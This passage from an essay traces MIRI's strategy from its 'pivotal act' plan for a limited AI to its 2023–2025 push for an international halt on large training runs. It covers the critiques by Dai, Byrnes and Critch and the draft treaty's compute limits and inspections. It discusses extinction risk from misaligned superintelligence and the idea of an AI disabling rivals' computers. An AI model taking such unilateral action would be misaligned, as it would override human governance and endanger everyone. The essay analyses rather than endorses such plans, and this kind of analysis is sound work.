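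He thought only a "miracle" could help, meaning that some part of his understanding of the problem would have to be wrong. Even then, somebody would need to work on the new idea in secret, with trustworthy colleagues and a lot of computing power. He knew of no group that could do this, so the 2017 requirement for an adequate project was still unmet four years later. He wished that laboratories such as DeepMind would let researchers keep results private without losing pay or promotion, because every published advance shortened the time until somebody built AGI.

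One participant asked whether it would be hopeless to push for widespread public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for. He thought the push might gain three months, or two years, while using up a lot of goodwill, and everyone would still die at the end. He also thought the public might come to fear the one project that could have taken advantage of a miracle, or officials might use the fear as a reason to build AGI first themselves, to keep it in good hands.

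A participant pointed out that public hostility to the genetic modification of humans had probably slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public had rejected the good uses along with the bad ones and driven the science into other countries. He said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he could not see how it would lead to victory.

The genetics example is better evidence for a halt than he allowed. He was looking for a public reaction precise enough to spare one good project, because his plan still needed that project. A campaign to stop every project would not need that precision, though research could still move abroad.

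On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was an April Fool's joke, and MIRI had adopted no such policy, but the pessimism was real. According to a critic's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky claimed that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. By the same summary, he claimed that people should try to raise the log odds of survival by thinking of themselves as dying with dignity.

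The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log odds are the logarithm of that number. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both steps double the odds. Using log odds doesn't change which of two actions is better when one clearly gives a higher chance of survival, but it makes small improvements feel worthwhile to people who expect to lose. The critic was willing to assume that Yudkowsky was right about the danger and about log odds, but found the idea of dying with dignity depressing and demotivating. The critic preferred to look for "outs", a card-game term for the cards that could still win a losing hand.

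*Six Dimensions* appeared at the end of May. A reader asked Bensinger whether to feel encouraged or discouraged by his remark that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer focusing their own efforts on alignment research. Bensinger answered, "Discouraged". Both men thought that their past research had failed and that MIRI's existing projects were moving too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. But Bensinger still considered direct work on alignment the most useful thing the world could be doing, and he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches. So in mid-2022 MIRI's staff were not yet telling people to put a treaty first.

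MIRI's leaders no longer defend the idea of a careful group building superintelligence first. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that the builders' good intentions don't matter with current methods, because the AI won't take on the preferences of whoever is closest to it.

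### Trust and cooperation

In the preface to the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky reports that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, had reminded him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He wrote that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His gloom was about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. He thought people should coordinate even if it gained only a year.

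In 2022 Critch went further and argued that planning pivotal acts damages trust and cooperation. This is plausible because if a laboratory intends to disable its competitors' computers, they have little reason to slow down or share their safety research with it, and governments have good reason to treat it as a threat. The secrecy that MIRI wanted makes this worse, because outsiders cannot check whether a closed project is as well-meaning as its members claim.

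A participant in the discussion of Dai's post argues in defence that there is an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who will build a powerful AI anyway on what to do with it. That may clear the adviser of wanting power. But a rival laboratory or a foreign army has as much reason to worry about a builder who was advised to follow the plan as about one who thought of it.

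In a December 2022 essay, Katja Grace questioned the habit of dismissing a slowdown altogether. Grace discussed one reason for this habit, the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that campaigning would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful developers, and so let others take the lead. The argument fits the 2017 plan very well, because anyone relying on the most careful developer to have a long lead will be reluctant to support a measure that might take that lead away. A halt that binds everyone would not have this effect, but people who thought such a halt was impossible had little reason to distinguish it from a slowdown in one country.

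### Dai's case against MIRI's plan

Dai argues in his post that the earlier plan, to build a powerful Friendly AI, was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. MIRI would have built its own novel and controversial views about the nature of morality into the AI. A small team could also have missed hidden problems. A team cautious enough to see this would never have been confident enough to switch the AI on, which would have made the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, which most of the world would not have agreed to. Dai also blames the plan for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race, which he thinks MIRI could have foreseen, and for leaving little attention or money for people who wanted a pause.

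Dai thinks that most of these objections also apply to the later plan for a limited AI, though that plan would have depended less on MIRI's moral philosophy. One alignment researcher replied that, given the stakes, a team with a real solution should probably go ahead if it had checked everything several times and found a sane way to govern the project. Dai answered that experts in cryptography have published supposed proofs that an algorithm was secure, and that even after the whole field had the chance to check them, someone has found a false assumption years later. Dai argued that a small team working quickly and in secret would be much less likely to catch its errors.

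Carl Shulman had been more hopeful about small teams about fourteen years earlier. He thought one of the main reasons to have a small team was that it could abandon a line of research it couldn't show to be safe. MIRI did eventually stop, but this is only limited evidence against the charge of recklessness, because its researchers never had a design that looked close to working. Dai calls this lucky, and thinks MIRI might well have destroyed the world itself otherwise.

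Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended MIRI's plan in a comment he described as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He agreed that the plan had terrible problems, but thought that every other way of building superintelligence shared them. A large international laboratory would also miss hidden dangers, put a few people close to enormous power, and have to make philosophical choices. He therefore thought these faults counted for little against the plan unless there was a better alternative.

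It would be better if nobody built superintelligence. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in the long run, because he expects building it to take good ideas and little computing power. If he is right, somebody will eventually take the risks on Dai's list. But his defence fails if governments can keep everyone from building it for several decades.

As an alternative, Dai proposed in 2011 investing in ways to produce many more geniuses, such as embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until those people were old enough to work on alignment. Yudkowsky had considered human enhancement and was not certain that Friendly AI was the easier or safer option. He wrote that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found an enhancement method that was easy, safe and powerful enough to matter. Byrnes objects that extra geniuses would probably speed up dangerous AI research as much as safety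 research.

Dai wrote in a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that his main disagreement with MIRI in 2011 had been about its confidence that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. He suspects it is now overconfident in the other direction, about how difficult alignment is. He puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50%, for a total of about 75%. He counts any future that loses most of its potential value as doom, not only extinction. He thinks that risk is more than enough to justify a pause.

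He worries that if MIRI tells the world that alignment is nearly hopeless and researchers then appear to make progress, MIRI will lose credibility, and so might everyone else who had called for a pause. This could happen even if the progress only looked real to people who can't tell the difference. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turns out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too. That is fair to MIRI, but it doesn't help people who want a pause for other reasons. Dai's numbers show that a halt can be worth supporting even for someone much less certain than MIRI.

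### Did MIRI turn to governance too late?

MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. During those years, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, and AI became a large industry. One could conclude that MIRI should have campaigned for a halt much sooner.

It is hard to see what a campaign could have achieved in the first ten years or so. AI was weak, few officials had heard of AGI, and nobody knew that dangerous systems would need so much hardware that inspectors could find it. Talking about the danger also spread the idea that AGI was possible. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first came across that idea in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

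The history Dai cites against the plan to build a Friendly AI is better evidence about the effects of publicity. Byrnes points out that building a Friendly AI and telling people about superintelligence were separate decisions. He doubts that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since they took a very different technical approach and probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful. Publicity may well have brought AGI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment. In 2004 Dai himself urged the institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", which would have carried some of the same risk.

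MIRI's choices from about 2016 to 2022 are harder to defend. Training runs were growing, a few companies dominated the chip industry, and somebody could have studied how to track chips or inspect data centres without frightening the public. MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten people over the next two years, most of them software engineers. Two or three researchers on verification would have noticeably enlarged a field in which Dafoe counted almost a dozen people. Their work would have added little to the race and would have been useful later, whether or not governments were ready to listen at the time.

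A public campaign in those years is harder to judge. Yudkowsky reasonably feared that officials would respond by trying to build AGI first, though nobody tested whether they would. MIRI would also have been asking for drastic measures before most people had used an AI system that impressed them.

MIRI's pessimism also affected people who did not work there. One researcher in the discussion of Dai's post had read Yudkowsky's writings around 2011 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015. The researcher remembers believing that nobody could stop AI research from accelerating, and that the only option left was to prepare the theory for a minimal AGI that could shut the research down. The researcher now sees many important flaws in that view and no longer knows why it seemed convincing.

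## What changed MIRI's mind between 2022 and 2024?

MIRI lost most of its remaining hope in alignment research and gained a little hope in governments. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave these two reasons in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI had been losing hope in alignment research for years, but its hope in governments came almost entirely from events in 2023, when politicians, journalists and leading AI researchers began to talk publicly about human extinction from AI.

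### Less hope of a technical solution

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan to replace the research programme it had abandoned. It continued some older research on a smaller scale, talked with other researchers and wrote up its views, but found no technical plan it believed in. When Nate Soares handed leadership of MIRI to Bourgon in 2023, he wrote in MIRI's announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen "many hopeful paths before us".

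Meanwhile, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Some of MIRI's staff found these models more impressive than they had expected. They already thought AGI might be close, but now it seemed more plausible to them that few or no new ideas about algorithms were needed to build an AI able to destroy the world. If progress depends on a new insight, it may stall for decades. If larger versions of existing systems are enough, developers mainly need money and chips.

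In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. MIRI attracts people who expect AGI soon, so the poll is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it helps explain why MIRI changed its mind. MIRI had already spent about ten years on mathematical alignment research without getting close to a solution, and half of the researchers polled expected AGI within nine years.

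Yudkowsky thought lack of time was not the only problem. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as writing on Twitter that he no longer believed "this civilization as it stands" would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought its academic institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. He and Soares both believed people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Yudkowsky had asked in 2021 what a delay would be for, and this is his answer. It also means he would consider a halt of a few years far too short.

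Soares was pessimistic for a different reason. He thought alignment was a normal scientific problem, though somewhat awkward because people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had much experience working with it. He despaired because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most researchers to see the need until it was too late. On this view, more time would help only if researchers also changed what they worked on.

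One commenter thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The commenter compared alignment to the search for the ether, the medium that late nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. They looked for it for decades, until Einstein did away with the need for it. The commenter thought a similar change of concepts might solve alignment within ten years.

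This is a fair objection to anyone who is certain that alignment will take generations. But the example also supports Yudkowsky. The commenter mentions that Lorentz and Poincaré, who already had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never fully accepted it even after Einstein had published. Physicists had no deadline for accepting the theory, but the companies building the most capable AI would have to recognise the right answer to alignment before they finished building it, and reject wrong answers that looked just as good.

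Another commenter complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Someone else demoralised by MIRI's pessimism replied that MIRI should do what it believes will work, not trick others into trying by pretending. MIRI could hardly have hidden its reasons for changing course. Still, the complaint resembles Andrew Critch's point that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling.

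### The public reaction in 2023

The update describes the political change as a shift in the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme. MIRI had previously aimed its outreach mostly at technical people who might do alignment research. Ordinary people and officials turned out to be more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected.

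Its first example is the reception of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The following month, TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in which he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. He wrote that people hearing about the danger for the first time were "sensibly saying 'maybe we should not'". The number of non-specialists who reacted this way had surprised MIRI's staff.

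This surprise is a reason to trust MIRI's earlier pessimism a little less, because MIRI had predicted the public's reaction without talking to the public very much. But the people who approached MIRI or listened to a long interview with Yudkowsky were not a random sample of the public. It is also easy to agree that "maybe we should not" build superintelligence before anyone has mentioned the downsides of stopping.

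The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, though the views came from readers who thought it absurd as well as those it convinced. It also reached the government quickly. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI and taken charge of its newsletter, wrote that it had "prompted some concerned questioning at a White House press briefing".

The transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), is less encouraging. A reporter first asked about an open letter, published the day before, in which many people warned of profound risks from AI. Jean-Pierre replied that "a comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. She mentioned the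 comprehensive process again and ended the exchange by thanking the reporter "for the drama".

The press secretary's reply is the only official response to the article that MIRI mentions. It shows that an official could find the claim funny and move on to the next question, although it is hard to imagine a reporter asking about it three years earlier. The reply was off the cuff and did not make policy, and no government could have considered the proposal in a day or so.

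*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* also divided people who were already worried about AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, one reader welcomed the White House question and thought things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. If people already worried about AI object to part of the plan, foreign ministries probably will too.

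*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that warnings of extinction work on the general public. It argues that people "simply don't react well" to them because they avoid reminders of their own death, misunderstand exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives. If this is right, the people MIRI met may have been unusually willing to think about the subject. However, the paper applies general findings about human psychology to AI, while MIRI was reporting how people had responded to the actual message.

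Surveys are better evidence than web traffic of whether the message got through. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counted those who mention AI unprompted. In a comment on the update, someone from the group told MIRI that it had also measured the TIME article's effect, and that the numbers were "actually pretty good". But someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still oppose a treaty, or think that their own country should build the AI first.

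### Scientists, executives and senators

MIRI considered the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "pivotal". Both are founders of deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. After 2023, it was much harder to argue that even AI professors couldn't be convinced of the danger. Officials could no longer dismiss the risk by saying that only outsiders believed in it, and those who wanted to take it seriously could cite two of the most respected people in the field.

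Their statements are good evidence that governments could come to see AI as a danger to everyone, which they would have to do before agreeing to a halt. The statements are weaker evidence that governments would sign any agreement, because scientists can't tell a government whether its rivals will keep their promises.

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention a halt or commit the signatories to any action, and the three companies continued to build more capable AI. Someone could sign it because they wanted a treaty, or because they thought their own company was the best to handle the danger.

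The statement was still useful to MIRI. In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky had not expected any event to make it socially acceptable to act on AGI. The statement at least made it acceptable to talk about extinction. Because it was public, each government could also see that other governments had heard the same warning from the same people. This helped reduce the risk of one country becoming alarmed alone, although governments could hear the warning without believing it.

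The best evidence about politicians came in December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators invited sixteen people, including Bourgon, to a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI could lead to a doomsday scenario. Senators and their staff listened and took notes. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this much interest at the beginning of 2023.

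The forum matters more than web traffic because senators can act on AI and the organisers came from both parties. Bourgon also gave the senators a written statement of the policies MIRI wanted. But a senator can attend a discussion without political risk. Ratifying a treaty would require two-thirds of the senators present to vote for it despite objections from some of the country's most valuable companies.

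All of this evidence concerned whether people would listen. None of it came from the Chinese government, which would have to be part of any serious agreement, and none of it showed that countries could check each other's data centres or would keep a treaty once it required sacrifices. The events of 2023 mainly weakened MIRI's doubt that states would ever agree, and only the first part of that doubt, which was whether their leaders would take the danger seriously.

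Raising the alarm also became less risky in 2023, though MIRI did not give this as a reason. In 2021 Yudkowsky had worried that frightened officials would try to build AGI first. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had already shown governments that AI was powerful, and companies were already racing, so MIRI's warnings could no longer start a race, though they could still make it worse.

MIRI called the new situation only "a glimmer of hope" and thought that public opinion would have to shift further before the world did enough. It also had a reason to start before officials were ready, because if a major but survivable AI disaster frightened them later, they could build on existing laws and proposals. In 2022 Soares had doubted that such a warning shot would change much. He may have been right about an unprepared government, and MIRI now wanted governments to be better prepared.

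### A small chance, but larger than the others

In MIRI's announcement, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. He thought the situation was still bleak, though a little less so than it had seemed a year earlier.

To illustrate with invented numbers (not MIRI's estimates), suppose MIRI once gave a 5% chance that somebody would solve alignment in time and a 0.5% chance that governments would halt AI. By the end of 2022 it has lost most of its hope in alignment, and during 2023 it gains some hope in governments.

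| Invented chance of success | Before 2020 | End of 2022 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving alignment first | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| An international halt | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Either one, if they don't overlap | 5.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

At first, alignment is ten times as likely to succeed as a halt. By January 2024, a halt is four times as likely to succeed as alignment, even though its chance is still only 2%. This reversal doesn't require anyone to have become confident in a treaty. The middle column also fits MIRI's position in 2021 and 2022, when it had lost faith in its old plan and had no better one. The bottom row fits Bourgon's remark about the past year, since the total chance of success rises from 1% to 2.5% during 2023 but stays well below where it began.

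In this example, neither change alone would have put a halt ahead of alignment. If hope for a halt had risen to 2% while hope for alignment stayed at 5%, MIRI would have kept alignment first. If hope for alignment had fallen to 0.5% while hope for a halt stayed at 0.5%, the two would have tied.

The table doesn't show how the two plans are connected. A halt isn't a success by itself, because people have to use the time it gives them. MIRI kept alignment research as one of its three objectives, alongside policy and communications, but doubted that the research would have time to succeed unless policy gave it more. A halt would therefore make alignment research more likely to succeed, but a little more alignment research wouldn't slow AI developers down.

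An organisation has to consider how much difference its own work would make, as well as which plan is most likely to succeed. By 2023, several AI companies and other groups employed people to work on alignment. MIRI (2024) argued in its December update that few scientists were candidly explaining the danger to policymakers or the public, and that it was in a good position to do so. That would be a reason for MIRI to move into policy even if the two plans were equally likely to succeed, provided MIRI was good at work it had rarely done before.

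### How much depends on technical pessimism

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, gives the clearest account of the role that technical pessimism played. He says on his profile that he speaks for himself unless he indicates otherwise. In a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai asked why MIRI relied so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. Bensinger replied that he was not nervous about assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time. Without that premise, he wrote, he would "be much less gung-ho about government intervention".

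So the events of 2023 alone cannot explain the change. Someone could agree with MIRI that the public and the Senate had become much more receptive, but think that researchers had a good chance of solving alignment within ten years. That person might want sensible regulation but would have little reason to make a worldwide halt the first priority, since it would be costly, would probably fail, and might delay AI that was going to turn out well.

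It also means that progress in alignment should count against MIRI's position. Bensinger accepted this, and thought MIRI should argue against progress that was only apparent and openly treat major real progress as a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. This standard is honest but may be hard to apply. If Yudkowsky is right that institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, outsiders will not be able to tell whether MIRI is dismissing a result for good reasons.

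Dai had made the related point that if officials can't judge alignment research, they also can't judge whether MIRI is right that it is going badly. Bensinger agreed that this was a serious constraint, but answered that officials can check some simpler facts much more easily: the problem is unsolved, experts do not agree on how to solve it, and most leaders in the field see a serious chance that nobody will solve it in time. An official who has read the statements of Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives can accept all of this without trusting MIRI.

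Those simpler facts don't establish MIRI's view that a solution is very unlikely, but a government may not need to share that view to support a halt. MIRI had to be very pessimistic about alignment to prefer a plan it expected to fail. A government decides whether the halt happens, so it doesn't face the same low odds of success, and a much smaller risk of extinction might be enough to persuade it. It would still have to worry about whether other governments would join.

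Dai wanted MIRI to also discuss other reasons for slowing down, for instance that people may not be wise enough to use a superintelligence even if they can control it. Another comment in the discussion warned against emphasising the danger that the wrong people would control it. A government that hears this may conclude that the right people should build it first. A government that believes MIRI's message that nobody can control a superintelligence has no such reason to race.

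### How MIRI reorganised itself

MIRI began to change its leadership before it explained its new strategy. Bourgon, who had been chief operating officer and had handled much of MIRI's daily business for years, took over the senior role on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky, who already had a large influence on strategy, became chair of the board. MIRI announced these changes in October 2023. Soares wrote that growing awareness of AI had opened up "new social and political possibilities", and that Bourgon was better placed than he was to take advantage of many of them.

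The board also gave Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky separate budgets for technical research because they disagreed about which kinds were most promising. MIRI continued to pursue alignment research, but its leaders no longer agreed on a single direction for it.

Two new managers arrived with the new structure. Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google who had since worked as a relationship counsellor, built a communications team to explain the danger more briefly and clearly than MIRI usually had. Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist, managed research. In a footnote to the January update, she disagreed with ranking policy and communications above research. In a communications strategy a few months later, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

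In April 2024, according to Stewart, MIRI was also starting a team for technical governance, the engineering and scientific side of regulating AI. The team consisted of Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. It planned to study the weaknesses of "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, to advise policymakers, and to answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union, the United Nations and NIST, the American standards agency.

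This was a modest start on what MIRI now considered its best chance. MIRI had spent years studying how an AI might reason about itself but had done little work on how inspectors might find one. The team's first list of tasks also mostly covered existing proposals, and it drafted an international agreement later.

MIRI is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits its political work. It may publish research and explain it to officials, but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying for or against particular legislation, and it may not support candidates for office. MIRI therefore works with organisations that are legally freer to campaign. A member of its communications team wrote in 2024 that MIRI did some work in Washington, though its charitable status limited this.

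The same person said MIRI had seemed quiet in 2024 because it spent much of the year making the change. It had to hire and train people for work that its existing staff had not joined to do. In December, MIRI reported that it was preparing a book, a new introduction to the danger and papers on governance. By then it was also saying, more bluntly than before, that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. This is compatible with its January update, which said such an effort would probably fail.

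MIRI could afford the change because it had money left over. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, but donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021, as it was scaling back its alignment research. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. It projected spending of $5.6 million in 2024 and, as the new teams grew, between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for a little over two years.

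MIRI did not know who would fund it after that. The donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 had not necessarily wanted to pay for a political campaign. MIRI thought new donors might be easier to find, because the case for not building superintelligence until people are ready is much simpler than the case for its mathematical research. But it warned that without them it would have to change its plans drastically.

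Donors also had little evidence to go on. A year later, in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone from MIRI admitted that its record was little help in judging its future projects, because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before. They suggested looking at the book and its publicity, which had also been new to MIRI.

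## What agreement does MIRI propose?

MIRI proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban large AI training runs worldwide. Inspectors would monitor most AI chips, and governments would restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build. MIRI's governance team published the full text in November 2025, two and a half years after Yudkowsky outlined its core in a few paragraphs.

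### The demands of the TIME article

Yudkowsky's article for TIME came out on 29 March 2023, the same day as an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky considered a six-month pause better than nothing, but didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

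He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but was ready to drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

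Finally, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the countries in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to say openly that preventing extinction from AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would run some risk of one to stop large training runs.

Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and others accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He responded in two notes over the next two days. He explained that he had meant countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also argued that countries should announce in advance what would make them use force, because wars start when this is unclear.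 He answered the accusation of violence by saying that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had been frank about what his proposal could require so that people could argue it was too much.

The article's wording supports his account of what he meant, but the passage was alarming on any reading, and he had left readers to work out who would be launching the nuclear weapons. A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the draft before joining the organisation later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake, but did not regret the demand itself. The editors had not foreseen how people would react, and would probably have made the meaning clearer if they had.

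The threat of force was essential to the plan. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. In the second note he still thought a plan would be hopeless if every country had to sign voluntarily. But he thought a group of powerful countries could enforce a halt even if, say, Russia refused to join, provided they were willing to strike a data centre in a country that hadn't signed. He accepted his critics' point that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this.

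The article gave no figure for the cap on training. It also didn't explain how inspectors would check what a data centre was doing, or who would decide whether a country had broken the rules.

### The off switch as a fallback

In *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI's communications aimed to explain why governments urgently needed to shut down frontier AI development, and to make the case for an "off-switch", the capacity to impose a halt later. A politician who isn't yet convinced that superintelligence would be fatal might still accept the case for an off-switch.

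MIRI considers the off switch second best. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says in a footnote that governments might prefer to start with steps that don't stop AI research but keep a later shutdown possible. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. It adds that MIRI's governance team is nonetheless working on proposals for governments that prefer this approach.

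Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could take immediately, many of which would help to build an off switch. Governments could find out where the world's AI chips are and how smugglers move them. They could pay for research on chips that report their location or the kind of work they are doing, and test whether satellite images reveal data centres. The United States and China could set up a hotline and refrain from building secret data centres. These measures would let governments carry out a halt sooner after deciding on one, though they would not themselves stop a company from training a larger model.

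### The draft treaty of September 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and the draft treaty on its website put the TIME article's demands into legal language. Its writers say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they offer the text as an example for governments to improve.

The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member country would have a vote in a conference that met at least once a year. A council of 15 would supervise the agency. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect the other ten members from different parts of the world. The council would decide most questions by majority vote. The agency's staff would inspect data centres, monitor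 training runs and decide which research to ban.

Two months later, MIRI's governance team published a revised version that kept nearly all the technical limits but moved most of the power to the United States and China. The team called it an "agreement", a change of name that one person involved described as mostly rhetorical. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026.

### The fifteen articles

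The text borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) and the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (START I). It also draws on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Function | Articles | Main models |
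|---|---|---|
| Purpose and definitions | I, II | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Governing bodies and revisions | III, XIV | IAEA, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Limits on training and research | IV, VIII | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, US Atomic Energy Act |
| Control of chips | V, VI, VII | START I, INF, IAEA inspections |
| Detecting violations and testing models | IX, X, XIII | Chemical Weapons Convention, IAEA |
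| Disputes and use of force | XI, XII | Chemical Weapons Convention, UN Charter |
| Withdrawal | XV | Chemical Weapons Convention, Outer Space Treaty |

Scher and colleagues note that precedents show only that countries can agree to a measure of this kind, not that it would work for AI. The first article of their proposed agreement goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is modeled. Under that treaty, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them. Members of the AI agreement would also promise to help stop superintelligence in countries that hadn't joined, or at least not to get in the way. This promise is stronger because, if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the agreement could not survive even one failure.

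### Limits on training

The agreement sorts training runs by the number of operations they take. The times below assume that the chips work at half their maximum speed and use a fast, low-precision number format.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
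| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours |

Training GPT-4 took more than ten times as many operations as the agreement would permit, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore set the computing limit below the level they considered dangerous, leaving some margin for better algorithms.

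A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. They could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

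Sixteen H100 chips are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. To train a model for longer than about a week, such a laboratory would need permission from both the United States and China. This is a large intrusion into ordinary research, and a Chinese official could refuse permission to an American university for reasons unrelated to safety.

A separate rule would let people keep using AI models that already exist, but would limit further training ("post-training") of these models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them.

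### Control of chips

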